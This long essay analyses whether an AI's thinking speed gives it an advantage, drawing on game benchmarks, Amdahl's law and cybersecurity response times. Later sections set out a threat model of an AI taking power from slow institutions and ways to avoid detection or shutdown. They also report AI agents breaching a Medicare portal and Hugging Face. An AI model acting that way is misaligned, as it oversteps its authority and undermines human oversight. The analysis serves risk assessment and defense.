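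GPT-6.1-sol was better than Jev at five of the six games when the games paused, but much worse on average when they didn't. In *Snake*, it typically took 14 seconds to answer, and the snake moved about 21 squares in that time. In ten games it ate roughly one piece of food. Pan and colleagues ran it at medium reasoning effort, and a lower setting might have done better in live play.

Jev also lost half its score when the games ran live, and half of what remained when they ran at double speed. The best model tested took 0.8 seconds to answer and averaged 16.6, while the fastest took a quarter of a second and averaged 7.4. Once a model could answer within about a second, the quality of its choices mattered more than the remaining delay.

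Pan and colleagues then used the slow model to teach the fast one, in four steps:

1. Jev plays live games, and the program records where it fails.
2. GPT-6.1-sol goes back to saved moments from those games, with the clock stopped or slowed, and tries other moves.
3. It writes short instructions, and Jev tries drafts of them at live speed.
4. Jev keeps the new instructions only if they raise its score on a separate set of games.

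The lessons were simple, such as releasing the jump button before jumping again in *Mario*, or keeping an escape route open in *Snake* instead of chasing food into a corner. After two rounds, Jev's average on fresh games rose from 13.5 to 24.2, with no help from GPT-6.1-sol during play.

The practice was essential. When GPT-6.1-sol wrote instructions just from reading about Jev's failures, the score after one round was 13.1, slightly worse than with no teaching. The score was 14.1 when only the teacher practiced, 13.1 when only Jev did, and 19.4 when both did. The comparison is rough because the amount of practice differed between these versions, but studying the record of past games evidently wasn't enough, and the teacher also had to find out what other moves would have led to.

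The same instructions also helped other models, though unevenly. One small model's average rose from 12.2 to 25.1, but about four fifths of that gain came from a single game.

This resembles both the shortcut from orientation to action in Boyd's diagram and Guderian's war games before Sedan. Guderian, however, could not replay the real battle, and Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs an environment that can be saved and reset.

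### Opponents that also have to hurry

The player has no opponent in *Snake* or *Tetris*. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) introduces a shooting game in which up to four models either work together to collect coins or fight until one is left. The game can wait for every player to answer, or it can advance every 250 or 40 milliseconds, in which case a model that hasn't answered stands still.

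In the free-for-all, the slowest model won at every speed:

| Model | Typical latency | Game waits | 250 milliseconds | 40 milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1 Pro | 3.2 seconds | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.5 seconds | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Qwen-3.5 9B | 0.1 seconds | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Gemini took more than thirty times as long to answer as the small Qwen model but still scored over four times as much. Gemini's accuracy fell from 82% of shots on target to 23%, but only about 3% of Qwen's shots hit, which gave Gemini plenty of time to respond.

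A separate set of matches included a better fast opponent, a simple bot that followed fixed rules with almost no delay. When the game waited, the larger Qwen-3.5 27B scored 0.45 and the bot 0.25. With 40-millisecond steps, the bot led 0.31 to 0.25. The bot makes no plans, although its programmers had to work out beforehand which rules would be useful. Of these tests, this one probably comes closest to showing a fast player with poor judgment overtaking a slower, cleverer one, but it required a game that moved 25 times a second.

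Models differ in skill as well as speed, so Wang and colleagues also tested a single model with added delays. Qwen-3.5 27B averaged 0.33 with no added delay, 0.18 with one second and 0.12 with three. Because the model stayed the same, the added latency must have caused the decline.

They also tested central command. In the cooperative game, one model could control all four characters and see everything they saw, or each character could have its own copy of the model and no way to communicate. Central control worked better when the game waited for each decision. But the single model had more to read and write, and its latency was about one and a half times as long. When the game advanced every 250 milliseconds, most of the benefit disappeared, and at 40 milliseconds there was little or none. Prussian headquarters faced the same trade-off between central control and speed, though the four characters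 had identical training, which most armies lack.

### Learning when to stop thinking

AgileThinker and Jev's teacher both divide the work between a slow model and a fast one. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single small model to control how long it reasons (*Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, late November 2026). The model trained on *Snake* and *Frogger*, a traffic-crossing game. Both games kept running while it reasoned, and new observations appeared partway through so that it could revise its decision. Training began at a slow pace and gradually sped up.

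The researchers then tested the new model on a harder version of *Frogger* that it had not practiced, where the frog must cross the road and come back. At the fastest pace, the game advanced each time the model generated 50 tokens, about two or three sentences. A model trained only in paused games lost every time because a car hit the frog while the model was still reasoning. A model with a fixed limit on its reasoning always moved in time but won only 24% of games, losing the rest through bad moves. The new model won 69%, lost 19% by waiting too long, and lost 12% through bad moves.

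It also did much better than AgileThinker, which seems to weaken the case for dividing the work, but the comparison was uneven. Schneider and colleagues built their version of AgileThinker from the model trained in paused games and gave it at most 400 tokens per step, whereas Wen and colleagues had always given it at least 4,000. A pair of models trained under time pressure might have done better.

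The new model's success still depended on slow preparation. It played at least 160,000 practice games before the test and learned from them when a quick move was safe. Some thinking during play also remained useful. A version trained to act without reasoning was never better than the new model, even at the fastest pace.

### How far the results carry

The games are short. A match in ROAR lasts at most five minutes, and *Snake* in Wen and colleagues' test ends after 100 moves. A few games make the player manage fuel or ammunition, but none requires a choice between winning now and being stronger in the long run, so long-term planning has little chance to help. The live tests of language models also provide clean descriptions of the game, often with exact positions. A system that had to find the enemy in camera footage would take longer and would sometimes be wrong.

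More importantly, hardly any of the opponents adapt. Traffic and falling blocks don't exploit a player's habits. The models in *Street Fighter* and ROAR fight back, but they don't adjust to an opponent from one match to the next. In most of these games, an agent could be as predictable as the table tennis robot Ace without being punished for it, so the results may make fast reaction look safer than it is.

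The latencies will also soon be out of date. GPT-6.1-sol's 19-second latency includes network delays and depends on the hardware that runs it. If the model became ten times faster, it would still be about two squares behind in *Snake*. But even a 19-second delay hardly matters in a contest where the situation changes over days. The scores from the paused games are the better guide to such a contest, and the slower model usually played better in those games.

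## 1967 to 2026: how the world's own pace limits fast decisions

In the live games, researchers chose how fast the world moved, and most moves had a visible effect within a few steps. Outside games, a side usually has to carry out its decision and then wait to see what happens. Faster thinking alone doesn't shorten the time either one takes.

### Amdahl's law for a decision cycle

Gene Amdahl (1967) of IBM described a limit of this kind for computers. About 40% of the instructions computers ran were "housekeeping", or managing data, and these apparently had to run in order. A special-purpose machine might halve that share, but with a fifth of the instructions still running in order, adding processors could make it at most five times as fast. On slightly more generous assumptions, Amdahl put the limit at seven times.

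The paper contains no equations, but its argument leads to the formula that computer scientists call *Amdahl's law*. Suppose thinking takes up a share *p* of a decision cycle and becomes *s* times faster, while everything else takes as long as before. The whole cycle then speeds up by

1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If a headquarters spends four days of a ten-day cycle thinking, *p* is 0.4. Even instant thinking would leave six days, so the cycle can never run more than 1.67 times faster. If a team defending a computer network spends 55 minutes of a 60-minute cycle thinking, then thinking 100 times faster cuts those 55 minutes to 33 seconds and the whole cycle to about five and a half minutes.

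| Thinking speeds up by | Ten-day cycle speeds up by | 60-minute cycle speeds up by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.56 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 1.66 | 10.8 |
| No limit | 1.67 | 12 |

Once its thinking is a hundred times faster, the network team spends about 90% of each cycle on other things. Halving the time those take would make the whole cycle nearly 20 times faster than it was originally, while making the thinking instant would make it only 12 times faster.

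The share of the work that gets faster, *p*, can change, however. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on chip design, gives the example of a project that spends 20% of its time writing designs. Writing them 20 times faster makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast. But *Between Spark and Silicon* also says AI may speed up debugging and checking, which would raise *p*.

Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a faster machine usually take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner. At Sandia National Laboratories, a machine with 1,024 processors achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 on three scientific problems that grew with the machine. For problems of fixed size with the same share of serial work, Amdahl's formula gives speed-ups of only about 110 to 200.

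The headquarters could do the same and examine a hundred times as many options in its four days. But it would still find out only once every ten days what its last decision had done. Extra analysis would also bring diminishing returns, as it does in chess and forecasting.

### Environmental clock speed

*Environmental clock speed* is how quickly the surrounding world responds to actions and returns usable feedback. The name adapts a term from Charles Fine, a management scholar at MIT, whose *Industry Clockspeed and Competency Chain Design* (1996) compared industries by how quickly their equipment, products and organizations changed. Intel expected a billion-dollar chip factory to be obsolete in four years, while Ford expected a plant of similar cost to earn money for twenty. Boeing launched slightly fewer than two major new aircraft a decade, and Disney aimed for one big animated film a year.

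An industry's rate of change can differ from its speed of feedback. A film takes far longer than a weekend to make, but its first weekend in theaters often determines whether it succeeds. Parts of a single product can also develop at different rates. Fine's example is an airplane's airframe, engines and electronics.

Fine thought good market and technology forecasts were critical in fast-changing industries, because firms have to invest in the next temporary advantage before it is obvious. A chip maker can't wait until demand is certain to start building a factory, because the factory's useful life is so short.

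The table below assumes a week of thinking before each action and shows the most that instant thinking could speed up the whole cycle. The wait for cells comes from Dario Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), and the wait for an AI model comes from *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The hour for software and the two years for construction are illustrative, though Chan and colleagues say that new hardware depends on manufacturing and construction cycles lasting years.

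| Action | Wait for a result | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a software change | 1 hour | 169 |
| Releasing a finished film | 3 days | 3.3 |
| Growing cells for an experiment | 2 weeks | 1.5 |
| Training a large AI model | 3 months | 1.08 |
| Building a factory | 2 years | 1.01 |
| Waiting for the next US presidential election | 4 years | 1.005 |

Acting more often during the wait may not help either, since the bounds for delayed feedback depend on how many results have come back. A side can look for an earlier sign of the result, as politicians do with opinion polls. Amodei hopes for reliable biological markers of aging, because measuring lifespan directly in a trial takes decades. But a side that adapts quickly to a misleading sign, such as the number of targets struck in Iran, gets better at producing that sign rather than the result it wants.

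### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks what would limit an AI that was smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, ran as millions of copies, and worked 10 to 100 times as fast as people. His essay lists five limits: the outside world moves at its own speed, data may be missing, some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict, laws and habits restrict what people and AI systems can do, and physical laws rule out some things.

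Amodei still expects such an AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up. By Amdahl's formula, AI would have to shorten, skip or overlap at least nine tenths of the time research now takes. He doubts that 100 years of progress could fit into one year, because experiments take a certain amount of time and researchers must repeat them a certain number of times.

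Amodei's main reason for optimism is that a small number of discoveries drive much of the progress in biology, and that scientists could have made many of them earlier. They had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The missing idea seems to have caused most of that delay. Famous cases of late ideas are a poor guide to the average project, though, and Amodei calls his estimates guesses.

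Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* argues that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier, and that even the best drug candidates still have to be tested in people. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, adds that legal agreements to share data between universities take many months. Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows trials, but attributes much of the delay to drugs that barely work.

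Weak drugs are slow to test because their trials need more patients. If about half of patients recover without treatment, the rule of thumb for A/B tests requires about 1,600 patients per group to detect a 5-percentage-point rise in the recovery rate, but only about 64 to detect a 25-point rise. A more effective drug can therefore have a shorter trial, though it takes just as long to see whether each patient stays well. Regulators approved the COVID mRNA vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks they could have done it in two. But Epoch AI's *AI 2030* predicts that any drug approved through clinical trials by 2030 is already in development.

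### Waiting fewer times

Suppose developing a treatment takes ten rounds of research, each with six months of thinking and a six-month experiment, for ten years in all. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster, the project still takes just over five years. A team that thinks at the old speed but predicts well enough to skip half the rounds finishes in five. In a slow environment, foresight can therefore save as much time as a hundredfold gain in thinking speed. A team with both would need about two and a half years.

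Parallel trials can save time too. Suppose each experiment has two possible results, and each result calls for a different next experiment. A lab can run the first experiment and both possible second ones at once, which takes three experiments instead of two but only one wait. For ten rounds, pairing them up takes 15 experiments and five waits, while running every possible experiment at once takes 1,023 experiments and one wait. If the lab can predict which results are unlikely, it can skip the experiments that would follow them. Parallel trials won't work if the second experiment needs a tool that the first one has to produce, and a government can't fight the same war several ways at once.

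Simulations can provide feedback faster than the real world. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, contrasts AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing itself for a few hours, with self-driving cars, which took over two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. But feedback from outside real conditions can be misleading. The software company Epic made a tool for detecting sepsis that used, as one input, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The tool looked accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

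How much can better thinking make up for scarce experiments? Amdahl's law assumes that it can't at all. Economists use a more flexible formula, in which the greatest possible speed-up is

1/(1 − *p*)ᵏ,

where *k* is 1 under Amdahl's law and rises as thinking becomes a better substitute for the other inputs. If thinking starts with half the weight, the ceiling is 2 when *k* is 1 but 32 when *k* is 5. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a setting equivalent to *k* = 5, and reports that unlimited superintelligent labor would then speed up AI software progress about thirtyfold. It also quotes researchers who know of no good estimate of this quantity, so the formula mainly shows how much depends on it.

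### How quickly people change their work

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the main delay comes after a method is invented. Developers have to turn it into products, people have to start using them, and organizations have to change how they work. After Edison's first central power station, almost 40 years passed before electric motors raised productivity much, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and retrain workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect this process to take decades for AI as well.

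They also write that human speed limitations are "irrelevant in most areas". Where people are too slow, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automatic tool and leave people in overall control. This describes much office work reasonably well, but the essay explicitly excludes military AI, so it doesn't show whether the same is true in war.

AI companies have changed their work much faster than factories adopted electricity. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits to over 80% between January 2025 and May 2026. These companies have unusual expertise and mostly digital work, so a hospital or ministry may take far longer to make similar changes.

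Slow diffusion also protects less against an opponent than against economic disruption, because an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for anyone else to adopt it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* explains that Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument about jobs on slow diffusion and their argument about misuse on society's ability to build defenses.

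### Bottlenecks in 2026

Automation has shortened writing and analysis the most. According to Chan and colleagues, AI was doing 26% of Anthropic's research and development work in August 2026 with people supervising only in broad terms, up from 1% in March. In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026), scientists used AI to write a report on climate change. Of these scientists, 54% estimated that it had made the work two to three times as efficient, and 31% said more than ten times. These are the participants' own guesses about writing an assessment, not about collecting new climate data.

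Some checking has become faster too. According to *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026), formal languages such as Lean have removed a critical bottleneck in mathematics by letting computers check proofs. The paper also describes laboratories that let programs order experiments as a service. This saves paperwork, but any cells involved still take as long to grow.

When people must still check the results, a small share of the work can limit the speed of the whole process. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that even if AI does 99% of the execution, the last 1% of human oversight remains the bottleneck. By Amdahl's law, if that 1% also took 1% of the original time, the whole process can speed up at most a hundredfold.

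Chan and colleagues consider whether AI research could speed itself up. Using estimates based on past progress, they calculate that full automation could make it ten times faster within about a year and a half, if no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks, less than half the length of a three-month training run. Developers might get around this limit by repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence of how much slow steps like training runs would matter.

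Estimates for the whole economy differ even more. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, model the tasks that remain hard to automate as "weak links". According to a summary by Markus' Academy, an economics webinar series, their model allows explosive growth, but with a 75-year delay. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues in response that automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti assume, and projects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in their fastest scenario. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites another model in which sufficiently fast automation overcomes the bottlenecks. The disagreement is largely about how soon machines can take over the slow tasks, which can't be determined from the current speed of software.

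### Moving to a faster contest

A side that thinks quickly can also choose a contest where thinking takes up most of the cycle. Chan and colleagues expect that cyberattack and cyberdefense could both move at the speed of AI. In biology, AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each recipient.

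Jones (2026) similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay the benefits of AI, because most of them need to be automated first. But they may bring some of the dangers forward, because an attacker needs to damage only one.

The two decision cycles at the start of this section show how the gap can grow even if both sides have equally good AI. Suppose the attacker has the 60-minute cycle and the defender has the ten-day one. The attacker then completes 240 cycles for each of the defender's. If thinking becomes a hundred times faster for both, that number rises to about 1,570. The extra cycles matter only if the attacker can use them to damage something the defender needs. If the defender can prepare a rule in advance that blocks the attack automatically, it doesn't have to wait ten days to respond.

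## 2014 to 2026: machine speed against slow institutions

An AI that completed hundreds of decision cycles for each one of its opponent's might not need to predict well to win. Some people worry that an AI could use such a gap to take power from governments and companies altogether. The argument has four steps:

1. The AI thinks and acts much faster than people do, so it can act many times while an institution responds once.
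2. It can notice and correct its own mistakes before that response arrives.
3. Its plans therefore have to be only roughly right, and only for a short way ahead.
4. It keeps what it gains from the plans that work, until institutions can no longer take its power away.

Suppose each of the AI's plans has a 55% chance of gaining one unit of power and a 45% chance of losing one. After one round, the AI has a 55% chance of being ahead. After 1,000 rounds, the chance is about 99.9%, although its judgment is still only slightly better than a coin toss.

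This version combines the ideas of several writers, most of whom also expect an advanced AI to plan better than people.

### A world in slow motion

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described "speed superintelligence" in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024). A simulated brain running 10,000 times faster than a biological one could read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, the simulated brain could watch it fall for several hours, with time to order a replacement and take a nap. (A fall of one meter would seem to last about 75 minutes.) But it couldn't catch the cup without a fast arm. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading guide to the book, suggests that a fast mind might partly cope with the slow world by being tiny or virtual.

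Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, uses a similar picture to explain the danger. When Critch told people a story about how AI could go wrong, they usually thought of a way to prevent that particular failure and stopped worrying. In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch recommends showing them a slow-motion video in which people hardly move, then asking them to imagine AI systems deciding and acting ten million times faster than humans, who stand around like plants. Critch had tried the comparison on about 30 people, half of them with the video, and they seemed more thoughtful afterwards. Their reaction is some evidence that the picture is persuasive, but it doesn't show that the picture is accurate.

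The figure of ten million comes from comparing transistors, which can switch about a billion times a second, with neurons, which fire about a hundred times a second. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give a smaller figure in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They allow for a thousand consecutive transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike, which would still let a machine think 10,000 times faster than a person.

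Neither number measures how fast an actual AI thinks, an objection stated in the title of the post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*. In the live video games, GPT-6.1-sol needed 19 seconds to choose a move that a person could make in less than one. But *The Problem*, an introduction from Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute, points out that current systems already write prose and code orders of magnitude faster than any human.

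The argument doesn't depend on the larger numbers, however. A commenter on Critch's post thought a hundredfold speed-up was much more plausible, and that the argument would still mostly hold. Another compared that speed-up to a war in which one side gets only four days a year.

### Acting fast and thinking fast

Other commenters objected that faster thinking doesn't make machines move faster. The energy needed for a movement rises with the square of its speed, so a drone that moved 100 times faster would need at least 10,000 times as much energy. An AI that took over existing drones would have to fly them at about their normal speed. It would also have to wait for any people whose help it needed.

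One reply was that an AI could talk to thousands of people at once and hang up on anyone who wasn't useful. It could earn money from many jobs under different names and hire people for tasks that needed a human body. This seems to me the better version of the argument, but it relies more on numbers than on speed. *AI Could Defeat All of Us Combined* similarly argues that AIs of roughly human ability could win by outnumbering people and controlling more resources. Such AIs would need a lot of hardware and would have to cooperate.

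Yudkowsky and Soares accept that fast minds must sometimes wait for slower events in the world. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, they imagine a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours on horseback. A car ten times faster than the horse cuts the trip only to 72 minutes, because it doesn't shorten the remaining hour, as Amdahl's law describes. But they think a good reasoner can avoid much of the waiting. It may realize that old observations already contain the answer, find a quicker test, or combine several tests into one.

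Most of these methods require good predictions, so they are little help to an AI that is fast but has poor foresight. One exception is to build a device that works if any of the ten best guesses is true. This uses extra resources to make up for not knowing which guess is right, but the device still fails if all ten are wrong.

### Barak and Edelman's case against long plans

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman question whether superhuman planning would be worth much. They distinguish short-term goals, whose results people can judge on their own merits, from long-term ones. Designing a bridge or winning a chess game is a short-term goal in this sense, while maximizing a country's output over the next generation is a long-term one.

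They argue that skill brings diminishing returns as the horizon grows. A sophisticated forecaster can do far better than a simple rule over the medium term, but large social systems are chaotic enough that eventually neither can predict much.

People would also have their own AI. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They expect the AI engineers to be far better than unaided human ones, but an AI chief executive to have a much smaller advantage, if any. To take control, an AI would have to beat humans using powerful short-term AI, which is much harder than beating humans as they are today.

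Barak and Edelman draw part of their evidence from Swedish army entrance tests. Men who later ran the largest firms had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors and 0.6 for mayors. They reason that if processing information quickly were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, or about three standard deviations above average.

In the comments, some readers doubted that the test scores meant much, because boards and voters also choose leaders for other reasons. The scores in Barak and Edelman's table rise with firm size, from 0.4 for the smallest to 0.85 for the largest, so ability may matter more than they suggest. Another reader thought even a small advantage in long-term planning could lead almost everyone to adopt AIs that had it.

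A deeper objection was that chaos doesn't make everything unpredictable. Weather keeps returning to its average, but wealth and technology can keep growing for a long time. Nobody can say what a rival will do in ten years, but more money and more computers will probably be useful regardless. Barak answered that this predictable part is simple, so people can plan for it too. That is a good answer to the claim that AI would plan much better than people, but it doesn't answer the argument from speed, because a fast AI without much foresight would still know roughly what to collect.

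One commenter argued that an AI with no advantage in long plans would make short ones in fields where it was superior, such as hacking. Barak and Edelman also expect AI to surpass people at hacking. Their argument is about the limits of foresight, and it would hold even though AI forecasters have improved greatly since 2022. But it doesn't show that an AI needs foresight to win.

Their proposal for defense comes closer to answering the argument from speed. If people use AI to find and fix flaws, attackers and defenders both become faster. In the comments, Barak expected the balance between them to stay roughly the same. That would require institutions to apply the fixes about as fast as attackers can exploit the flaws.

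### How long institutions take

They are nowhere near that fast now. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) covers the break-ins that Mandiant, Google's security consulting business, investigated in 2025. CyberScoop reports figures from the telecom company Verizon's study of more than 13,000 organizations. The table compares the findings from both studies with three events of 2026.

| What happened | Time taken |
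|---|---|
| One criminal group handed a break-in over to another (median) | 22 seconds |
| The US standards agency assessed new results on cryptography | 3 days |
| An organization detected an intruder (median) | 14 days |
| Organizations fully patched a serious flaw (median) | 43 days |
| The Australian government learned of the Medicare breach | 2–4 months |
| California sued over the Hugging Face break-in | About 4 months |

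Patching has slowed from a median of 32 days the year before. Organizations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on a US government list of those known to be exploited, down from 38%. Meanwhile, attackers have sped up. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the average time from a patch's release to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 days in 2025, meaning that the first attack came a week before the patch on average.

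Patching quickly can still help when the average is negative. If attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it, the average is also −7 days, but an organization that patches within four days is in time for nine of the ten.

Part of the attackers' speed comes from preparation, which is also how Prussian timetables saved time. In 2022 the group that broke in typically took more than eight hours to hand over its access to a second group. By 2025 it was often installing the second group's tools during the break-in, which left almost nothing to do afterwards.

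Institutions can also fall further behind. The Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation* reports that the typical organization faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier, and that some bug-reporting programs had closed because of the backlog. Unlike an overloaded headquarters, which can discard old reports, an organization can't ignore old software flaws, because each one stays open until someone fixes it.

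### Three responses in 2026

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor, but a system trying to gain power could have acted many times in those months. If the government had needed a week to decide what to do, an instant decision would have saved only that week, whereas earlier notice could have saved months.

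In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR, an independent evaluator, published its *Brief independent investigation...* in August. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* reports that the state sued on November 16. These dates show how long outsiders took to explain the incident and seek a legal remedy, not how quickly engineers stopped the agents. A lawsuit comes far too late to interrupt the test, though it may change how the company runs its next one.

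The third response was much faster. On November 30 Anthropic published one of its models' results on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. Three days later the US standards agency said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security* that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

This response was fast partly because Anthropic had published the results, and the agency already had experts and written standards to check them against. A panel of outside cryptographers dated its first assessment November, so some experts had probably seen the work before it was published. The agency also only had to reach a judgment. If the standards had failed, organizations would have needed to replace them in a vast number of devices, which could have taken years.

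These three events suggest that a delay in discovering a problem can matter more than a delay in deciding how to respond. Three cases are too few to establish a typical response time, and none of them was an attempt to take over institutions.

### Surviving while slow

Kutscher does not consider 2025 the year when breaches resulted directly from AI. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) emphasizes AI more and credits it with shortening attacks from months to hours. Both could be right if AI sped up parts of an attack that people still directed. But if Kutscher is right, human criminals were already far faster than the institutions they attacked, and most of those institutions survived.

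Slow institutions have survived so far partly because criminals have limited time and mostly want money. Criminals can't attack every organization with an unfixed flaw, but an AI with enough hardware might attack many more targets at once. A company that loses its data can often restore it from a backup, but Kutscher reports that ransom groups now go after backups, which makes the damage much harder to undo. The survival of slow institutions is therefore only moderately reassuring.

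Evidence on how long intruders stay hidden gives less support to the argument from speed. Mandiant found a median of 14 days overall, but 122 days for both spies and North Koreans who had obtained jobs under false identities. One kind of spying software stayed hidden for nearly 400 days. The comparison is a little unfair, since ransom groups have to reveal themselves to get paid. Still, intruders who want to stay hidden tend to avoid doing much at once. An AI that acted thousands of times a day might attract attention, and slowing down to avoid this would remove much of its speed advantage.

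Detection has also become faster over the longer term. SecurityWeek reports that the median detection time was 146 days in 2015, more than ten times the 2025 median, although the median has risen slightly since 2023.

### Deciding in advance

Twenty-two seconds is too short for a meeting, but an organization can still respond in that time if it has already authorized its software to disconnect a suspicious machine. Kutscher recommends treating even routine malware alerts as urgent signs that a second intrusion is coming.

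How much an automatic cut-off should disconnect depends on how much harm a false alarm does. Suppose a successful attack wastes 10,000 hours of work. If disconnecting a laptop by mistake wastes one hour, the rule is worthwhile as long as more than about one alarm in 10,000 is real. If disconnecting a hospital's network by mistake wastes 5,000 hours, more than a third of the alarms must be real. An attacker who knows the hospital's rule could also set off the alarm to get the network disconnected. Like the robot Ace, a fast defense that always responds the same way is vulnerable to an opponent who has studied it.

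Governments can prepare too. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes designing institutions for new problems early and removing bureaucratic obstacles that would keep governments from using advanced AI. It also recommends that officials learn about the issues beforehand, so they need less time to catch up when they have to decide.

Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, goes much further, expecting AI to have full control of military operations in the most decisive early battles after 2030. Lacey expects any country that insists on human approval or supervision to lose. He assumes that AI will be able to do every cognitive task at least as well as people. Officers would then practice a form of mission command in which the subordinate is software. Lacey concludes that they will need to understand war more deeply, because they will have to express their intent before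 the fighting starts.

Lacey's evidence is that Maven made targeting five times faster and that adding Claude made it another ten times faster. Those gains don't show that a side with human supervision would lose, especially since enough people can check a great many targets. Taking people out of the loop would also make it harder for them to stop their own AI. A country might accept this to keep up with a rival and so become less able to resist the kind of takeover discussed here.

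### Defensive AI and control of hardware

Defensive AI can help most by making speed unnecessary. Barak and Edelman suggest using it to expand *formally verified* systems, which come with mathematical proofs that they have certain security properties. If the proof rules out an attack, the attacker gains nothing from trying it a million times. Commenters objected that writing down the right property can take enormous effort, and that a proof about software may not hold if the hardware has a flaw. It is also unclear how to verify a defense against disease this way.

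Defensive AI that only finds flaws could make things worse for organizations with long backlogs of unfixed flaws. It also has to help test and install the fixes, and someone has to allow it to do so.

People also control the machines that AIs run on. A comment on the post about processor speeds argues that an escaped AI without special hardware would run so slowly as to be "effectively dead", while AIs working with people would have the fast machines. This argument depends on how well people guard those machines. *Introducing Plan A*, a 2026 proposal for an agreement between the United States and China, would put at least 98.5% of China's AI chips in places that Americans could audit, with similar checks on American chips. If a country had ten million AI chips, up to 150,000 could fall outside these audits, but an AI confined to them would be far less powerful than one with access to all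 ten million.

Cutting the power stops even the fastest AI if every copy is in a building people control. If copies are running elsewhere, or if hospitals and banks depend on the same machines, people may hesitate to cut the power.

### The one mistake an AI can't correct

The calculation with a 55% chance of success let the AI fall as far behind as it liked and keep playing. A real AI might not get that opportunity, because people who discovered an attempt to take power could shut it down or retrain it. Suppose instead that it starts with a few units of power and is out of the game when it has none. If *p* is its chance of gaining a unit in each round and it starts with *k* units, its chance of never being eliminated is

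1 − ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ.

| Units at the start | Succeeds 55% of the time | Succeeds 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 75% |
| 3 | 45% | 98% |
| 10 | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Speed doesn't appear in the formula. A faster AI plays the same rounds sooner, but if it starts with one unit, it is still eliminated 82% of the time. Better judgment helps it far more. An AI that starts with ten units usually survives even with poor judgment. The argument from speed is therefore much stronger for an AI that already has money, copies of itself and people who depend on it than for one with a single chance to escape.

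Speed would matter again if the AI could win before people noticed or acted on a mistake. In the Medicare case, the government would have been several months late, and a delay like that has the same effect as giving the AI more units to lose.

Humanity has the same problem with superhuman AI. In *A Transcription of the TED Talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky argues that people must control it on the "first critical try", because a failure would kill everyone and leave nobody to learn from it. Policy regret, which counts the lasting harm of a first move, would be the right measure for both the AI and humanity. An AI deciding whether to act and a company deciding whether to release it both need some foresight, however fast they can adapt afterwards.

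### Authority, reporting and dependence

An institution can't use its advantages if nobody knows who has the authority to act. The Hugging Face break-in involved one company's agents, another company's computers, an independent evaluator and the government of California. Each party in such a case may know something the others need, and it may be that none has the authority to handle the whole problem. Agreeing beforehand on who can act would take little effort compared with working it out during an attack.

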